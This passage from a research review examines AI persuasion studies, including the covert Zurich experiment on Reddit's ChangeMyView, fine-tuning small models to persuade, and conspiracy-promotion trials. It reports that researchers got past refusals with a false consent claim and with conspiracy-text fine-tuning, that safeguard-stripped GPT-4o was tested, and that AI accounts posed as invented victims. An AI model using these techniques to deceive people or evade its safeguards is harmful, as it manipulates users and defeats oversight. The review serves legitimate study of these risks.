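- *Personalized*: the same three models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
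- *Community aligned*: a version of GPT-4o wrote the replies after fine-tuning on older comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies. A model judge compared them in a knockout tournament, a researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a delay of at least 10 minutes. The tournament resembles the re-ranking in the British experiments, except that Hackenburg and colleagues trained their scorer on measured changes of opinion.

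The "generic" condition lacked personal data, but its prompt was probably not basic. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a prompt from the researchers' planning documents. It suggested strategies such as logical reasoning, evidence, emotional appeals and personal stories, and told the model to adapt them to the tone of the other person's opinion. It banned lying about facts and real events, but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

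### The success rates

The table shows how often a comment earned a delta. The results for the three AI conditions cover 478 posts in total.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalized prompt | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The abstract does not give the size of each group, so a test of the generic prompt against fine-tuning has to assume equal groups of about 159 posts. The average of the two success rates is 12.9 percent, which gives:

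standard error = √( 0.129 × 0.871 × (1/159 + 1/159) ) ≈ 0.038

z = (0.168 − 0.090) / 0.038 ≈ 2.1

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.5 to 15 percentage points. The prompted comments probably did better, but the evidence is weak. If the groups were equal in size, the generic prompt earned about 27 deltas and the fine-tuned model about 14. One fewer for the prompt and one more for the fine-tuned model would have raised the p-value to about 0.07. Three conditions also allow three pairwise comparisons, and a p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

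The personalized prompt's advantage over the generic one was 1.2 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. This is consistent with the small benefit of personalization in Britain, with no benefit, or with a much larger one.

All three conditions beat the human comments by a wide margin, though part of this gap may come from how the researchers counted. They commented on 1,061 posts but excluded 583 that later disappeared from the forum. If people who kept their opinion were more likely to delete their post, excluding those posts would inflate the success rates. The remaining 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced any, the overall rate would be 70 / 1,061 = 6.6 percent, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or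 7.7 percent.

The human average also includes hurried replies, whereas each AI comment was chosen as the best of 16 drafts. Comparing the AI with individual users is a harder test. The generic condition did better than about 98 percent of people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the fine-tuned model did better than about 88 percent. Among the most successful of these users, who had earned at least 30 deltas, the figures were 96 and 75 percent.

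Willison raises a different objection to the human comparison. A person or model that can invent a relevant life story may be more persuasive than one that sticks to the truth.

### Why the fine-tuned model may have done worse

The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning made GPT-4o less persuasive, because nobody tested GPT-4o alone, without fine-tuning, under the same conditions. The prompted conditions used three models, and Claude or Llama could have written most of the winning comments. In that case, the comparison is partly between different companies' models. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) also listed the mixture of models among their reasons to doubt the findings.

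Using three models may also have helped because their drafts probably varied more than 16 drafts from a single fine-tuned model, which gave the judge more to choose from.

The training data may matter even more. The researchers trained GPT-4o on successful comments so that it would match the community's style and unwritten norms. Human replies on the forum earned a delta less than 3 percent of the time, while the prompted models' replies earned one about 17 percent of the time. Although the training comments were some of the forum's best, imitating people who were less persuasive than the models could easily have pulled GPT-4o towards the human level. The fine-tuned model's rate did fall between the human and prompted rates.

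As with supervised fine-tuning in Britain, the model also learned only from successful examples. Some of them probably succeeded more because the poster was already wavering than because the argument was good. Training on pairs of replies to the same post, one that earned a delta and one that didn't, might have worked better.

The judge could also have affected the result, even though it compared only candidates from the same condition. It may have been better at ranking the polished prose of an unmodified model than comments in the style of a Reddit user. If it favored polished prose, it would have picked the fine-tuned drafts that least resembled the training data and undone some of the effect of fine-tuning.

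It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned model had the same permission to invent a persona. If it didn't, or if it used that permission less, the difference may come from the made-up stories.

A cleaner test would use only GPT-4o, give it the same prompt with and without fine-tuning, and post one reply without a judge. Detecting a difference as large as the one in Zurich would take about 290 posts per version. For now, the results support only the narrower conclusion that fine-tuning a strong model on successful human arguments doesn't reliably make it more persuasive than prompted models that had no persuasion training.

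### What the comments contained

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to label 1,532 of them, which had a median length of 226 words. In 42.9 percent, the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience of trauma. About three quarters referred to outside sources such as laws or research, and 64.7 percent appealed to experience.

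They also found disagreement or correction in 93.3 percent of comments, as expected on a forum that requires direct replies to disagree. Most comments (72.6 percent) also included a concession to the poster or an acknowledgment of a reasonable concern.

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI comments relied on authority much more than human comments on the forum do. But their human figures come from earlier research, and they plan to compare comments from the same discussions in future work.

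The archive doesn't identify which model or condition produced each comment, so researchers can't use it to explain the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. For example, they can't check whether the fine-tuned model invented fewer identities, cited fewer sources or wrote less. Jaidka and Ahmed also didn't test which features were associated with more deltas, so the frequency of invented identities isn't evidence that they made comments more persuasive.

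### Did anyone notice?

According to the researchers, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence that readers couldn't recognize AI text than a test asking them to tell it from human text, since someone can be suspicious and say nothing. The forum's rules may also have discouraged users from voicing suspicions. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they reassured users that Rule 3 would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts.

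The researchers told users that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of their 34 original accounts within two weeks, which hid those accounts' posts from everyone else (The Washington Post, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, 2025). The other 13 accounts kept posting. Reddit's systems may have been responding to how the banned accounts behaved rather than to the text they posted.

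### No consent and invented victims

The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments and did not tell the moderators until March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators informed users on 26 April, writing that they would have refused permission and listing some of the identities the accounts had claimed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A researcher had checked every comment for harmful content before it went online, so the comments claiming these identities had passed that check.

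The prompt for profiling users falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers apparently wanted to keep the model from refusing.

The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The CMV Mod Team says the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. If that is right, the committee never reviewed the comparison between prompting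 and fine-tuning.

The researchers defended the secrecy by arguing that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that bad actors would not announce themselves. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method is much less harmful, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

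Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist, accepts that research sometimes has to be done without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she says this is acceptable only if no other method can answer the question, the knowledge is worth it, and participants afterwards get an explanation and a chance to withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

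Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Within days of the moderators' announcement, the university said the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. It also promised an investigation and a stricter review that would involve online communities before an experiment starts. The abstract remains available because Retraction Watch downloaded a copy before public access to the original ended.

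### Secret arguments outside a debating forum

The Zurich accounts hid that an AI was writing, but they argued openly with people who had asked for counter-arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which people knew they were using a chatbot but not that it was trying to persuade them. For eight weeks, some participants used an unmodified chatbot, while others used one instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion.

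The secret arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the experiment moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the standard deviation were 25 points, as in the tram example, these shifts would be 0.9 points and 9 points. The secretly persuasive chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment, so it may have argued much less.

The high success rates on ChangeMyView therefore probably depend on an audience that wants to hear the other side, so they are weak evidence of how well a prompted or fine-tuned model would persuade people who haven't asked for an argument.

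## Small open models trained to persuade

The Zurich researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which runs only on servers that OpenAI controls. Far more people can train and run a small open-weight model, because ordinary rented hardware is enough. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Antony Dalmiere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on 835 people. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change, although it had added almost nothing in the British study. Prompted GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than a single neutral sentence did. The experiment lacks the comparison needed to show that fine-tuning a small model works better than prompting a large one, even though these results look like strong evidence for it.

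### One Llama model, trained three times

The researchers started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. When they told it to "Increase persuasivity" in the system prompt, it still refused. To get past this, they trained it in three stages, each building on the last:

- *Conspiracy SFT*: the model learned to write the text of conspiracy web pages from their titles. This made it comply with the persuasion prompt.
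- *Persuasive SFT*: it learned to write an argument from a claim, using Anthropic's public dataset.
- *Preference optimization*: it learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim in the same dataset. The readers' opinion changes for the two arguments differed by more than 2 points.

The last stage used a variant called identity preference optimization (IPO), which minimizes

loss = [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

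The symbols mean the same as in direct preference optimization, and τ sets the target gap between the better and the worse answer. Direct preference optimization always rewards a larger gap, but IPO trains the model toward a gap of exactly 1/(2τ), which limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

The participants, all living in the United States, each read ten texts on issues such as expanding the Supreme Court, banning fossil fuels and keeping the penny. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after reading each text for at least 45 seconds. Every model tailored its texts to the reader's age, politics, personal values and other details. The control group read only the statement, such as "The penny should stay in circulation."

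| Condition | Participants | Mean attitude change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| Conspiracy SFT | 164 | 0.103 | 0.251 |
| Conspiracy SFT, then persuasive SFT | 175 | 0.178 | 0.257 |
| The same, then preference optimization | 176 | 0.185 | 0.247 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | 0.202 |

If the agreement scale ran from 1 to 5, like the study's scale for political orientation, a change of 0.178 would be about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale.

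In three planned tests, Dalmiere and colleagues found that persuasive SFT beat conspiracy SFT alone (d = 0.30, p = 0.006), preference optimization added nothing detectable to persuasive SFT (d = 0.03), and GPT-4 did not differ from the neutral sentence (d = −0.01).

They did not report an effect size for the SFT model against GPT-4, but their means and standard deviations are enough to calculate one:

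pooled standard deviation = √( (174 × 0.2571² + 163 × 0.2022²) / 337 ) = 0.232

d = (0.1784 − 0.0547) / 0.232 = 0.53

The 95 percent interval for this calculated value runs from about 0.32 to 0.75. By Cohen's rule of thumb this is a medium effect, but the standard deviation used here is that of each person's average change over ten issues. These averages vary much less than single answers, so the same shift produces a larger d than in the tram example.

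The result for preference optimization is consistent with a modest benefit, since its interval extends to 0.24. The training pairs were also poor, because they came from data the model had already seen and at most three people had read each argument. Many of the "better" arguments may have had more persuadable readers rather than being more persuasive.

### The comparison that is missing

The original Llama model, before any of the three stages, refused when prompted to persuade, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. Their d of 0.30 instead compares the SFT model with one that had just been trained to write conspiracy web pages. That training may have made the model worse than the original Llama at writing a short argument, so part of the gain could come from SFT restoring that ability.

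The SFT stage also apparently used all the claims and arguments in the dataset, whether or not an argument had changed anyone's mind. Claude models had written many of the arguments, so the small model may have learned to write well-organized arguments like a stronger model does, which is useful but doesn't require data on what persuades people. The researchers chose the training settings using a model judge that checked only whether the output was coherent.

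A more specific prompt might have provided the missing comparison, because a model that refuses to "increase persuasivity" may still agree to write an essay in favor of keeping the penny. A Llama model of the same size shifted the views of people in Britain by 5.93 points in conversation without persuasion training, though Hackenburg and colleagues had trained it on general conversations that contained no refusals.

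GPT-4 can't stand in for the missing version, because the calculated gap of 0.53 also reflects differences in size, developer and general training.

### Why did GPT-4 have no effect?

The result for GPT-4 is hard to reconcile with other experiments. A generic message from GPT-4 moved Americans by a few points on immigration and schooling, and a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved British adults 6.1 points. If the new experiment used a 1-to-5 scale, its data rule out GPT-4 beating the neutral sentence by more than about 1 point out of 100. Opinions on the ten issues should also have been easy to change, because the researchers chose the issues on which opinions had changed most in an earlier debate experiment with GPT-4 by Salvi and colleagues.

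*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models were more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade. It attributes this partly to longer, more elaborate messages with less hedging. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found a near-zero difference between models and human persuaders, but this doesn't support the null result either, because human persuaders do change minds.

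Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model needs personalization or careful prompting to persuade. But they report that GPT-4 had both a persuasive prompt and the participants' personal data.

The article includes neither GPT-4's prompt nor its texts, so it is difficult to know what went wrong. GPT-4 may have written balanced overviews, or it may have used the personal data to argue for whichever side it expected the reader to favor. The researchers averaged changes towards and away from the statement, so the effects of arguments on opposite sides would have cancelled out. If either happened, the experiment is a poor measure of how persuasive GPT-4 can be, and the gap of 0.53 is overstated.

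### How solid is the analysis?

The researchers did not preregister the experiment, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They call this an oversight and say they had fixed both in advance. Nobody can check that claim, but the result for persuasive SFT remains statistically significant after correcting for three tests.

Their planned method, analysis of covariance, compares the groups after adjusting for people's starting opinions. It assumes that the leftover variation is normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and that starting opinions affect attitude change equally across groups. The data violated all three assumptions. With more than 150 people per group, the shape of the distribution matters little, and a test that allows for unequal variation gives nearly the same result when comparing the SFT model with GPT-4.

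The dependence on starting opinions matters more, because a single average can hide large differences between people. In a follow-up analysis, persuasive SFT added 0.146 to attitude change among people with low initial agreement, 0.075 among those in the middle and 0.019 among those with high agreement. People who already agree have less room to move, which may fully explain this pattern.

Other figures in the follow-up contradict the main results. They put GPT-4 0.127 above the neutral sentence at the middle of the range, although the adjusted means are 0.054 and 0.057. They also put the preference-optimized model 0.121 below the SFT model, even though its adjusted mean is slightly higher. The gap between the SFT model and the neutral sentence is also 0.121, so the comparisons may be mislabelled. A reanalysis of the public data could settle this.

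Such a reanalysis should also treat the issues separately. The researchers averaged each person's starting opinions over all ten issues, so someone who strongly supports space exploration and strongly opposes enlarging the Supreme Court counts as a moderate. The average change also varied by issue, from 0.02 for whether social media make people stupid to 0.22 for statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico.

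### Learning from likes

Anthropic's dataset is small because a person has to read an argument and report an opinion for each data point. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) instead used Twitter likes, which are far more plentiful.

The researchers collected 180 million tweets from company accounts and found 1.57 million pairs in which one tweet had received far more likes than the other. The tweets in each pair came from the same account, were posted at most 45 days apart, and usually had similar content. The researchers then fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to turn the less popular tweet into the more popular one. They also trained it to predict a tweet's likes and to write tweets for a given number of likes.

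Another model, which the researchers call the oracle, judged the results. It compared rewrites from different models, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. A model with a lead of D points should win this share of comparisons:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Model | Elo rating for rewriting text | Expected wins for the fine-tuned Vicuna |
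|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Vicuna | 1287 | – |
| GPT-4o, prompt with five examples | 1231 | 58% |
| GPT-4, prompt with five examples | 1204 | 62% |
| Unmodified Vicuna, prompt with three examples | 897 | 90% |

This experiment tested the same model with and without fine-tuning, which the experiment with conspiracy texts did not. Fine-tuned Vicuna did far better than the unmodified model and also beat much larger prompted models.

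But the oracle had learned from the same collection of tweets, including those in the test set. A fine-tuned model that picked up the oracle's quirks would score well even if real users saw no improvement. The oracle did learn something about likes, since it identified the more popular of two real tweets about 81 percent of the time, but it may not reliably judge new tweets from a model trained on the same patterns.

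Likes are also a poor measure of persuasion. People who follow a company's account often like the company already, and a tweet can become popular because it announces a prize draw. Some pairs also differ in content, so a model trained on them may learn which topics are popular. In one pair, a university's less popular tweet suggests things to do after exams, and the more popular one recommends nearby hot springs.

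Singh and colleagues did use data from people, but to test how well their fine-tuned model could predict a reaction, which is a different skill from causing one. The model was given a participant's initial opinion and the argument they had read in Anthropic's experiment, and it predicted their final opinion. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the real final opinions, compared with 0.07 for unmodified Vicuna, 0.23 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-4o. Most participants' opinions moved by a point or less, so a model could do well on this test by repeating the initial opinion.

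### Learning from a simulated listener

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used a simulated listener to train a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. A simulated listener is a model that plays the person being persuaded. It can answer thousands of persuasive messages an hour, and researchers don't have to pay human participants. During reinforcement learning, the Llama model tries different messages, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring messages more probable.

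The listener was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to act as a fully rational agent. It rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. The score was simply

reward = listener's support after the message − listener's support before it

The claims came from Anthropic's dataset, ChangeMyView and two collections of online debates. The table shows the average rise in support before and after training with one of the two algorithms tested. The other gave similar results.

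| Listener | One message | Three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 → 1.45 | 1.34 → 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

Over three turns, the gain with the original listener was 0.17 points on the seven-point scale, or 81 percent of a very low starting value. Larger models did better with prompting and no training. Llama 3.1 8B raised support by 0.42 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.27.

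The choice of listener affected the results far more than training. Before training, the same small model moved Mistral by 1.34 points and Llama by 0.21. At least one of these listeners must be a poor guide to how far the model would move people, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

Cheng and You asked 45 people to read conversations and judge whether the listener's changes of opinion were reasonable. They approved of the direction of these changes in 77 to 85 percent of cases. But the participants did not report their own opinions, and they did not read the trained model's arguments, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the persuasive messages in those conversations. A listener can also react reasonably to false evidence. In one sample conversation, DeepSeek-R1 cites precise statistics about prison sentences and evictions. The listener could not check them, and training on such a listener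 rewards convincing statistics whether or not they are true.

### Do simulated listeners react like people?

The small model's gains carried over from Llama to Mistral and Qwen, which suggests it had learned more than how to exploit one model. But models may share reactions that people don't have. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView in which only one reply had earned a delta. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply changed their view.

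The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the real poster 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only (58.9 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.178. The worst model's kappa was 0.079. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so success with three different models is weak evidence of success with people.

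Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because posters differ in how readily they award a delta, and a person guessing for them might not do much better. But the models' errors also followed a pattern. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in material that wasn't in their post, while models favored replies that stayed close to it. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. A persuader trained with these models as listeners could learn to echo people's own words, and so become less persuasive to humans.

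A simulated listener can even rank two persuaders in the opposite order from human listeners, so choosing a persuader by its success in simulation can mean rejecting the better one. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested persuaders in a game where they had to find out what a listener knew and wanted, then reveal the right facts. When the listener was a strictly rational program, OpenAI's o3 won 6 percent of games and human persuaders won 29 percent. When the listeners were people, o3 won 51 percent and human persuaders won 34 percent. Each persuader played only 43 or 44 games with human listeners, so those percentages are uncertain, but o3's rise from 6 to 51 percent is much too large to be chance.

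One experiment did find that training on simulated listeners carried over to people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write pairs of product sales pitches, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities who chose between them. They then fine-tuned Llama on the winning pitches and the customers' comments. Simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches to the unmodified model's in 55.9 percent of comparisons, and real people did in 56.2 percent (520 of 925).

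Unlike the conspiracy experiment, this one included a comparison with an unmodified Llama, and the result suggests that fine-tuning can make a small model's writing more appealing to people. However, the researchers measured only perceived persuasiveness, by asking people which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't measure purchases or changes of opinion, and they tested only one model and one task on people.

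The training also raised the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product, from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. After similar training on social media posts, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen3 8B, another small model, but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for Llama.

Simulated listeners might become more useful if they differed from each other as people do. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave listeners different mathematical rules for changing their beliefs. One of these rules is

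new belief ∝ (strength of the evidence)^β × (old belief)^α

When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard for rational belief. A listener with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and one with α above 1 gives too much weight to what it already believed. Small models trained against a mixture of such listeners changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than those trained only against rational ones. The advantage held against GPT-5-mini, which wasn't used in training. But GPT-5-mini is also a language model, and a mixture of listeners varied enough for persuading one model may still leave out most of the ways people resist arguments.

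## Conspiracy conversations with and without a model's safeguards

Most of the training described so far was meant to teach a model to argue better. Fine-tuning can also make a model more persuasive by removing the safeguards that make it refuse. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard GPT-4o with a version fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. The standard model increased belief in conspiracy theories about as much as the altered one, because it hardly ever refused. Some newer models do refuse, and prompting alone may not be enough to make them argue for conspiracy theories.

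### One prompt for both versions

The January 2026 version of the paper covers three experiments with 2,724 Americans, about 900 in each. The first used the altered GPT-4o from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. The second used the standard GPT-4o, and the third used the same standard model with an instruction to make only accurate claims.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Common choices included the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks and the origins of COVID-19. A model condensed the description into one statement, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. Half of them, chosen at random, talked with a model that argued for the theory, and the other half talked with one that argued against it. They could send up to ten messages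 before rating the statement again.

The researchers made the system prompts in the first two experiments as similar as they could. Both prompts told the model to be as persuasive as possible and stick to its assigned side, and allowed it to lie and invent evidence. The two experiments therefore fill one column of the four-cell table, with similar prompts before and after fine-tuning. However, this fine-tuning trained the model to comply rather than to persuade.

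Participants were not randomly assigned between the two versions, because each experiment recruited its own participants. Average age ranged from 47 to 59 across the groups, so a small gap between the models could be due to differences between the participants. The three experiments also had no control group that discussed a neutral topic. If ratings tend to rise when people answer the same question twice, promotion would look stronger than it is and debunking would look weaker.

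### The altered model was not clearly more persuasive

The table shows the average change in belief and the average accuracy of the models' claims. Another model, using web search, scored the claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. The two approximate figures are calculated from other published results, as explained below.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | Accuracy when arguing for | Accuracy when arguing against |
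|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | about 14 | similar to the last row | 70 | 79 |
| Standard GPT-4o | about 12 | similar to the last row | 77 | 89 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 | 91 |

If the first two experiments were about as precise as the third, the 2-point gap between the altered and the standard model has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the altered model could be anywhere from slightly less persuasive to about 5 points more persuasive. It was also less accurate on both sides of the argument, so the fine-tuning may have reduced its accuracy without clearly making it more persuasive.

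Removing refusals can only make a model more persuasive if it would otherwise refuse, and OpenAI's default training did not stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories on request. The result is therefore little evidence about fine-tuning that aims to improve a model's arguments, which could still make a model more persuasive when it already complies.

### Allowing only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the prompt still told the model to persuade, but only with accurate and truthful arguments. The model became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, raising belief by 4.8 points (95% interval 2.8 to 6.9), but debunked them about as well as before.

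Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't do what it was told. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, its first reply made no attempt to do so. Many of these conversations turned into debunking as the model went through the facts, and belief in them fell by 14.4 points on average. The overall effect is a weighted average of the two kinds of conversation:

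overall effect = a × E + (1 − a) × R

Here a is the share of conversations in which the model argues as instructed, E is the change in belief when it does, and R is the change when it doesn't. With the published figures,

4.83 = 0.854 × E + 0.146 × (−14.4), so E ≈ 8.1

The model therefore still raised people's belief by about 8 points when it complied. Costello and colleagues report a "relative efficacy reduction" of 67 percent compared with the standard model in the earlier experiments and 58 percent compared with the altered one. These percentages fit the other results only if they are the shares of the effect that remained. A true reduction of 67 percent would mean that standard GPT-4o had raised belief by about 25 points, twice as much as it lowered belief when debunking, but the paper describes the two effects as similar in size. If the percentages are remaining shares, the original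 effects were 8.1 / 0.67 ≈ 12 points for the standard model and 8.1 / 0.58 ≈ 14 for the altered one, which match the figures in the table.

By this calculation, the accuracy instruction took about 4 points off the effect by weakening the arguments, and another 3 because the model sometimes failed to argue for the theory at all. The 4-point estimate is rough because the theories the model still agreed to promote may have been the ones with the best evidence.

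The remaining 8 points show that a model can mislead people without saying anything false. It can list suspicious but true details and leave out the innocent explanation, which is known as paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy rose by 13.4 points with the altered model, 9.7 with the standard one and 8.2 with the accuracy instruction. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to correct in these conversations.

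In Britain, allowing a model to make things up had not made it measurably more persuasive than asking it to use evidence. The two results are compatible if lying helps more when there is less honest evidence to use, as when arguing for a false theory.

Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would leave the accuracy instruction out. The instruction is useful mainly to developers and companies that build products on a model, because they can add it to prompts their users don't control. Nobody tested it on the altered GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether it would work after fine-tuning has removed the safeguards.

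### Ratings, corrections and social media posts

Participants rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more collaborative than the debunking model, with stronger arguments and newer information, and they saw the two as about equally biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose more when the model promoted a conspiracy theory. User ratings would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of misuse, and training a model on such ratings could even encourage it.

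After the model had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers tried to reverse the effect on participants' beliefs. Participants read a notice saying that the AI may have given them false information, and answered questions to confirm they understood it. They then talked with a second model, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief in the conspiracy theory typically ended up lower than before the experiment.

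This shows that the new beliefs could be changed, but corrections outside an experiment would rarely be this good. They would usually come more than a few minutes after the conversation, from someone who hasn't seen the transcript, and without an admission from whoever set up the misleading chatbot.

Promotion and debunking also differed in ways that their similar average effects don't show. Debunking was more likely than promotion to produce very large changes in belief. It also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promotion had little effect on them. Someone who has become more suspicious after talking with a chatbot may not pass the theory on.

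### Does a debunking prompt need to ask for persuasion?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested which parts of a debunking prompt matter. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked about it with GPT-4. One group got the usual prompt, which told the model to counter the belief with reasons and evidence. Other groups got a prompt with one change, which told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, to keep its replies as short as possible, or to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

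Only the ban on evidence and reasoning made debunking substantially less effective. Debunking still worked when the model was told only to inform, and when its replies were about half as long. Lin and colleagues had found a similar drop when they banned facts in conversations about elections. So the instruction to persuade seems to add little to correcting a false belief once the model supplies relevant evidence.

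However, if telling the model to persuade increased the effect by 10 or 20 percent, the experiment would probably have missed it. The researchers planned the groups to be large enough to detect a halving of the effect, and only 127 people talked with the model that was told to inform.

In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, replacing the whole dialogue with a single tailored message did not substantially weaken the effect. In the British political experiments, by contrast, conversations moved people about 3 points more than a single message. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had already explained in writing why they believed the theory, so even the first message could address their reasons.

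### What changed in the revised paper

The revised version of the paper on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories adds a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 participants, and tests several newer models. The January version concluded that the altered GPT-4o increased belief as effectively as it decreased it, and that the standard model had very similar effects. The revised version extends this conclusion to other models more cautiously, reporting no consistent evidence that true arguments have an advantage when the prompt allows lying.

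GPT-5.2 was the exception, because it almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. The same model debunked them in *Just the Facts*, so refusal can be one-sided. This is probably what most people would want from a safeguard against false beliefs.

GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory, which left too few conversations to show whether it would be good or bad at it. Its debunking suggests that it could probably argue well for a conspiracy theory if it didn't refuse.

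### A test that counts attempts

FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval measures how often models refuse this kind of request. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) gave models 600 statements to argue for, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, statements that undermine human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as violence or human trafficking. Another model played a user who strongly disagreed. A third model judged whether each reply was a persuasion attempt, and a separate check identified refusals.

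The test needs no human participants, so researchers can include topics that would be unethical to try on people. The judge agreed with the majority of three human labelers on 84 percent of a sample that left out the obvious refusals. Using four other judges changed GPT-4o's attempt rate on the clearly harmful topics by up to about 10 percentage points, but the rate never fell below 50 percent.

Safeguards were much weaker against persuasion than against direct help. GPT-4o refused every time a user asked for help with the harmful acts, but when told to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried on 59 of the 100 topics.

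Kowal and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed by fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of first replies that were persuasion attempts.

| Topic | Standard GPT-4o | GPT-4o without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mass murder | 48% | 93% |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54% | 99% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 100% |
| Physical violence | 83% | 100% |
| Torture | 91% | 100% |

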